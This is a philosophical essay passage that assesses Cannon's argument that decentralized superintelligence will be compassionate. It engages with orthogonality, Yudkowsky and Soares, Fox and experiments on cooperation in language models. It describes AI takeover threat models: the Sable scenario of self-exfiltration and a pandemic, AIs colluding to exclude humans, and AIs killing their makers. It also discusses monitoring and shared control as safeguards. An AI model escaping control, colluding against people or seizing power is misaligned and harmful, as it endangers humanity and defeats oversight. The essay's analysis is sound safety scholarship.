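Others make the claim that Cannon avoids. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues that reasoning about a complicated goal tends to become ethical reasoning. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves unclear whether staples count, or whether clips count if they are too small to hold paper or if nobody can use them because the machine has turned all the people into paperclips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

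Petersen argues that a mind can correct its final goal without already having a deeper one. It can adjust its goals and beliefs until they form a coherent whole, as people do when they work out what they really want. This is Petersen's reply to the objection that correcting a goal takes a standard, which would then seem to be the real final goal.

Petersen then extends coherence to other people. A coherent machine has to plan consistently with its future selves, but software can split or duplicate itself, so there's no sharp line between a future self and a successor. The machine is also a successor of its designers, which makes their intentions relevant to its own goal. Since the designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, the machine tries to reconcile everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that plausibly is ethical reasoning.

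The doubtful step is from learning about the designers' goals to sharing them. A machine could study its designers to find out what they meant by "paperclip" without adopting their wish to stay alive. Petersen would answer that it could also work out why people want paperclips, and so aim to make useful ones, which need people to use them. That might lead the machine to keep a few people alive, but it falls well short of ethics.

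Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to program exactly, such as making clips of a specified alloy, shape and size. If a goal like that is enough for a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble." His argument therefore challenges orthogonality as a practical guide more than as a claim about possible minds.

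Cannon's argument does not require Petersen to be right, but if he is, even a singleton could be ethical, and Cannon's conclusion would depend less heavily on decentralization.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* in 2025 in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Goertzel grants that in theory an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have arbitrarily stupid values, but he says that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. For example, he says mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals do.

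This evidence is weak, because mammals also raise their young, and that alone could explain much of their warmth. Bostrom similarly says that we can expect motives like cooperation and loyalty in an evolved social species, but that an artificial mind need not have them. Intelligence doesn't reliably make humans compassionate either. Armstrong's examples of brilliant scientists range from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners.

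Goertzel has a better point about where AI comes from. Yudkowsky and others have argued that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel agrees that it probably wouldn't, but replies that people won't choose a mind at random and will instead build AI that starts with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

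Like Cannon, Goertzel wants decentralization, but he expects it to improve the AI's goals themselves. He thinks an AI is less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people help to develop and govern it.

### A possibility or a prediction?

Much of the current dispute is about whether orthogonality is only a claim about possible minds or also a forecast. The Arbital article distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that, for any feasible goal, some possible AI pursues it. The strong form adds that this AI needs no special complication or defect. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no unusual difficulty working out how to make many, so an AI that simply wanted paperclips shouldn't have unusual difficulty either.

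The strong form of the orthogonality thesis implies that if people try to build a nice AI and fail, the AI won't automatically decide to be nice. But even the strong form doesn't predict what people will build.

The 2026 essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* accepts that orthogonality is logically possible but calls it "almost certainly wrong" as a prediction about superintelligence descended from language models. It argues that an AI trained on a vast share of human writing would absorb the deep structure of human values, and that nobody has described how training could erase this structure while preserving the AI's abilities.

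That is a good reason to expect such an AI's goals to be less alien than making paperclips, but they would not necessarily be good. Human writing also records conquest, cruelty and a great deal of advice on how to get away with wrongdoing. An AI could understand our values without being motivated by them. Cannon recognizes this objection and tries to answer it with evidence from a current model. He would reconsider if experiments showed that more intelligent systems cooperate less with each other.

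*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, from April 2026, has a darker conclusion. Its author agrees that weird minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, but doubts that a self-improving AI would keep a goal as simple as making paperclips. The author argues that when AIs compete, those that value intelligence for its own sake should beat those that must keep reinterpreting an old goal as their understanding of the world changes. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument about the resources spent on producing useless paperclips.

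A paperclip maximizer could avoid most of that disadvantage by making no paperclips until it had defeated its rivals. It would still have to remember what a paperclip was, but this seems a small burden for a superintelligence. The April essay also concedes that one AI might win early and lock in a stupid goal, though its author thinks staying in control would remain very demanding.

Like Cannon, the essay's author reasons about which minds persist, but concludes that a superintelligence may be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive". Persistence alone doesn't favour compassion, so Cannon's argument also requires that the survivors depend on one another.

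Cannon also needs more than orthogonality. In 2021, he claimed that the more complex an intelligence becomes, the less we can predict its final goals. This doesn't follow from a growing range of possible goals. A restaurant can add dishes to its menu without making a regular customer's order harder to guess. Bostrom suggests that we could predict a superintelligence's goals from its designers' intentions, if the designers are competent enough, or from a person's motives, if the superintelligence was copied from that person's brain.

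If designers could reliably choose a superintelligence's goals, they might build a benevolent singleton, which would weaken Cannon's case against centralized power. His better defence is that choosing those goals may be very hard in practice. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with this, since a combination of intelligence and good values can be possible without anyone knowing how to build it.

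## Does the argument give humans reason to expect a safe AI?

Cannon agrees with AI-safety researchers that nobody should count on superintelligence to be kind. He said so in 2010 in response to a talk by Joshua Fox, who writes and lectures on the risks of AI. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways in which greater intelligence might lead an AI to treat people better. The AI might have practical reasons to do so, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They thought each was either insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately designed the AI that way.

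According to Cannon's summary of the talk in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Fox distinguished two kinds of benevolence. Instrumental benevolence comes from other agents' ability to monitor, punish and reward. Axiomatic benevolence is part of the agent's basic goals. Fox argued that superintelligence guarantees neither. We may be unable to monitor or punish a mind far more capable than ours, and most basic goals would leave out our welfare. An AI with a simple goal might use up things that people value. An AI with a complex goal might prefer any of countless arrangements of the universe's atoms, and people could survive in very few of them.

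Cannon "completely" agreed with Fox's conclusion that people should engineer benevolence into superintelligence and not wait for it to emerge. But the incentive mechanism Cannon worked out nine years later explains benevolence as instrumental, and Fox had already pointed out that instrumental benevolence fails when one side is too weak to reward or punish the other.

### Horses and inflexible minds

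Fox used people's treatment of animals, particularly horses, to show the limits of instrumental benevolence. Cannon replied that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests a broader view. This is a reasonable point about human progress, but it gives little support to his later argument, because horses didn't gain any power to bargain with us. If people now treat horses better, it is because some people came to care about them, which is closer to Fox's axiomatic benevolence. The example suggests that those with less power may have to rely on the values of those with more.

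Cannon also doubted that a non-benevolent superintelligence could last. He asked whether an AI could succeed at winning wars, making money or curing cancer if it destroyed the context in which those goals make sense. Fox had said that a goal-seeking superintelligence wouldn't revise its goal towards benevolence, because it wouldn't have the conflicting goals that lead people to change. Cannon answered that people and even existing computer programs balance competing goals, and questioned whether an inflexible intelligence would deserve to be called superintelligent.

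Cannon has a point that money is worthless without anyone to trade with. But an AI can be flexible about its methods without being flexible about its final goal. A chess program, for example, may change its plan after every move and still play to win. Cannon also suspected that a superintelligence would have to respond to the same evolutionary pressures that made humans more benevolent. But much of that pressure came from other humans of similar strength, so an AI without rivals wouldn't face it.

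### If one AI becomes dominant

The best-known current case for expecting disaster is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) explains their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Developers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can predict everything it will do from those numbers. Training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as though it wants things, much as a chess program behaves as though it wants to protect its queen. But the system may not want what its developers intended, just as humans ended up craving ice cream although evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced.

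Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with strange goals would see little use in keeping people around and would easily defeat them. It could think thousands of times faster than we do and copy itself in minutes. In their book's main story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, and eventually covers the Earth with power plants.

Sable is a singleton, so Cannon's conclusion doesn't apply to it. His Decentralization Assumption excludes such an AI, but assuming decentralization is no evidence that a singleton won't appear. Cannon's best reply is that he doesn't offer the assumption as reassurance. In July 2026 he described its latest wording as "more prescriptive" than earlier ones, and read that way, the assumption is a condition people have to achieve.

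In *AI Apocalypse*, Cannon (2023) wrote that Yudkowsky is "probably also right about the eventual destruction of humanity", unless superintelligence aligned with human values already exists. For the reasoning, he refers readers to the New God Argument, according to which a compassionate civilization probably created our world if we will survive and go on to create many worlds. If no such creator exists, we are less likely to survive and do so. Someone who accepts this reasoning but is confident that there is no creator therefore ends up close to Yudkowsky's view. Cannon's hope that humanity will survive AI seems to depend on the Creation Argument, although the Compassion Argument doesn't logically depend on it.

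Kraus gives more ordinary reasons for hope. An intelligent AI isn't necessarily powerful, and people could strengthen each obstacle that Sable overcomes. Laboratories could guard their models and pathogens better. Cheap AI systems could monitor more capable ones for signs of malice, and current systems might help researchers align later ones. An AI trying to take over might also have to defeat billions of people and billions of other capable AIs.

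These are good reasons to reject the claim that extinction is nearly certain, though Kraus adds that even a small chance is arguably too high. Most of them depend on people keeping AI under control, whether or not it is compassionate, and only the last resembles Cannon's argument.

### If AIs cooperate without us

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can't rely on other AIs to keep a dangerous one in check. If people can't steer one superintelligence, they can't steer the others either, and the AIs might cooperate with each other and exclude us.

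This case is harder for Cannon than Sable is, because his mechanism could work perfectly and still leave people unprotected. In his talk *The Second War in Heaven*, Cannon (2024) argued for decentralization partly on the ground that decentralized superintelligence "would almost certainly cooperate, ensuring alignment". His website summarizes the Compassion Argument in nearly the same words and specifies alignment with human values. But AIs that cooperate with one another aren't necessarily aligned with anyone else.

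The weak can have influence when their support decides which side wins. Suppose that ten AIs each hold 9.9% of the world's power, humanity holds the remaining 1%, and any alliance with more than half can impose its will. If the AIs split five against five, each side has 49.5%, and humanity decides the outcome. Now suppose there are eleven AIs with 9% each. Whenever they split, one side has at least 54% without humanity, so humanity's 1% never matters. Humanity is worse off in the second case, even though power is slightly more spread out.

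Trade is another possible source of protection, but it protects people only if something else already stops the AI from robbing them. The transhumanist philosopher Max More, whose 2023 article Cannon discusses, cited comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But suppose an AI gains $10 a day by trading with a person, and could gain $50 a day by using the land and energy that keep the person alive. Trading is better for the AI than leaving the person alone, but taking the resources is better still.

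Cannon's best reply is that a world in which people have no power isn't decentralized in the sense he means. He wants people to become superintelligent too. In his 2024 talk, he called for the "decentralized acceleration of intelligence, in both them and us". In *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion* (2026), he identified the central risk as machine intelligence diverging from human interests, and proposed "intimate integration" of people and machines as the remedy.

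That would solve the problem if it happened in time. But developers can copy and retrain software quickly, while human brains are much harder to upgrade, so AI may gain power faster than people do. Cannon doesn't assume that people will keep up. He wrote that our opportunity to shape superintelligence "will not persist indefinitely", which is a reason to hurry rather than feel safe.

### If the test comes too late

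Cannon's survival mechanism is about civilizations that last, and the people who build superintelligence might not survive to be part of one. He allows that a superhuman civilization may be entirely artificial. AIs could kill everyone on Earth, then cooperate stably with one another and last for a billion years.

Suppose 100 civilizations build superintelligent AI. In 40 of them, the makers and their AIs live together peacefully. In the other 60, the AIs kill their makers, and then half of these AI civilizations destroy themselves while the other half learn to live in peace. The survival test has removed every civilization that stayed violent, leaving 70 peaceful ones, but the makers had only a 40% chance of surviving the AI they built.

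Cannon could reply that the Courage Assumption rules this out. The assumption is that we will evolve into a superhuman civilization before we go extinct, and on the natural reading, being killed by our machines would count as extinction. But then he is assuming that we survive the dangerous transition, so his conclusion can't also be a reason to expect that we will.

Cannon has come close to making this objection himself. In his response to Fox, he warned against confusing "general benevolence with necessary human survival". In 2013 he conceded that evil superintelligence might still arise, and compared this to Mormon scripture, in which good keeps a general advantage over evil without ever annihilating it. Even if that advantage is enough for a cosmos with many civilizations, a single evil superintelligence could end ours.

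His 2021 case for decentralization makes this point even more clearly. Cannon argued that centralized power can do great damage in a short time, and that "humanity cannot endure arbitrarily large amounts of damage." This was his answer to critics who might say that centralized power is fragile, so decentralized power will win in the end. He is right, and an unkind superintelligence could likewise do too much damage before it failed.

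### Spreading power

Cannon expects a superintelligence's final goals to be hard to predict, so he recommends that people ensure every AI needs the help or permission of others.

Cannon considered two more criticisms in 2021. One is that decentralized power isn't inherently moral, so people must still cultivate ethics. He replied that decentralization cultivates cooperation, and that this also cultivates morality. But independent companies also cooperate when they form a cartel to fix prices, at their customers' expense. The other criticism is that removing a central power can lead to tribalism and war. He gave the answer described earlier, that fragmented power isn't truly decentralized.

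By 2024, Cannon had a more definite programme. He called singletons the greatest threat to humanity's future and advocated "formal decentralization", which keeps the rule of law but spreads authority. The separation of powers in the United States is an early example. He hopes for new forms based on blockchain, a technology that lets many computers maintain a shared record without a central administrator, though he admits he doesn't know the details. Blockchains could make it harder for one authority to falsify votes or seize money, but they couldn't stop an AI from making a pathogen. An AI that controlled enough of a blockchain network's computers or currency might also take over the network.

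Cannon rejects a moratorium on AI development, arguing in 2023 that secretive groups would carry on regardless. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. Cannon worries about the authority that would enforce such measures. In *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025), he endorsed the investor Peter Thiel's warning that fear of existential risk could produce a totalitarian world state. But he also rejected "indiscriminate acceleration", since AI can help centralize power as well as resist it.

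The obvious worry is that spreading powerful AI to avoid a dangerous monopoly would also give many individuals the ability to cause a catastrophe.

Cannon could answer much of this worry by distinguishing the power to act from the power to stop others from acting. Suppose ten people share control of a dangerous system, and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance per year of wanting to misuse it. Even with power spread equally among them in both cases, the yearly chance of misuse is about 9.6% if any of them can act alone and about 0.4% if at least two must agree.

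The separation of powers mostly works in the second way, by letting one branch of government block another. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download works in the first way, because afterwards nobody can reliably block its use. Cannon's case is much stronger for shared control than for universal access, and his phrase "decentralized acceleration" doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Raising AI well

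Several of Cannon's recent statements focus more on AI's character than on restraining it. In *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon (2025) calls AI humanity's "spirit child", borrowing the Mormon idea that people are spirit children of God. He thinks people have a duty to prevent concentrated control of its moral compass. He suggests that with our help, AI might gain moral agency and "eventually choose alignment with human flourishing", but he expects it to embody our cruelty if we treat it as a slave.

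In July 2026, Cannon interviewed Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which asked him what creators owe their creations. He answered that humanity owes AI what God owes us, including opportunities to learn, grow and join in compassionate creation, and that this involves genuine risk and some suffering (Cannon, 2026, *I Interviewed Fable 5 About Mormon Transhumanism*). Later that year, the theologian Ted Peters invited him to debate whether society should support AI "for enhancing humanity and even generating a posthuman species" (*Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*). Cannon took the affirmative side.

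Here he hopes for what Fox called axiomatic benevolence. An AI that had truly chosen to care about people would do so even if we were weak, so this hope addresses the case of many AIs and weak humans better than the incentive mechanism does. But it depends on people knowing how to raise an AI successfully, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that training an AI to be nice is enough. If they are right, freeing an AI's moral compass from its developers' control could also prevent the developers from correcting their mistakes.

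### Do more capable models cooperate more?

Experiments can test whether more capable AI systems cooperate more, which is a small part of this question. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had language models play a public goods game. Each player can keep some points or put them in a pool, which the experimenters double and divide equally. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, although the group as a whole does best if everyone contributes. An OpenAI model without built-in step-by-step reasoning contributed 96% of the time, compared with 20% for one of the company's reasoning models.

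In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models play a repeated game in which they could choose to join an institution that let players punish one another. Some conventional models sustained high levels of cooperation, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 struggled to. This counts against the view that intelligence alone improves conduct. It counts less against Cannon, who expects cooperation to come from the distribution of power. But the players here were equals who could punish one another, and the reasoning models still often failed to cooperate.

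Those models are now old, and neither experiment closely resembles a civilization. Keeping points in a game doesn't deprive the other players of anything they need to survive, and a model that contributes generously may be following its training without valuing anybody's welfare. A better test of Cannon's mechanism would make some agents much stronger than others and measure whether the strong ones still cooperated, especially with agents that had nothing to offer them. Even that test would differ in an important way from the future he is writing about, because people can still switch off the models they test.
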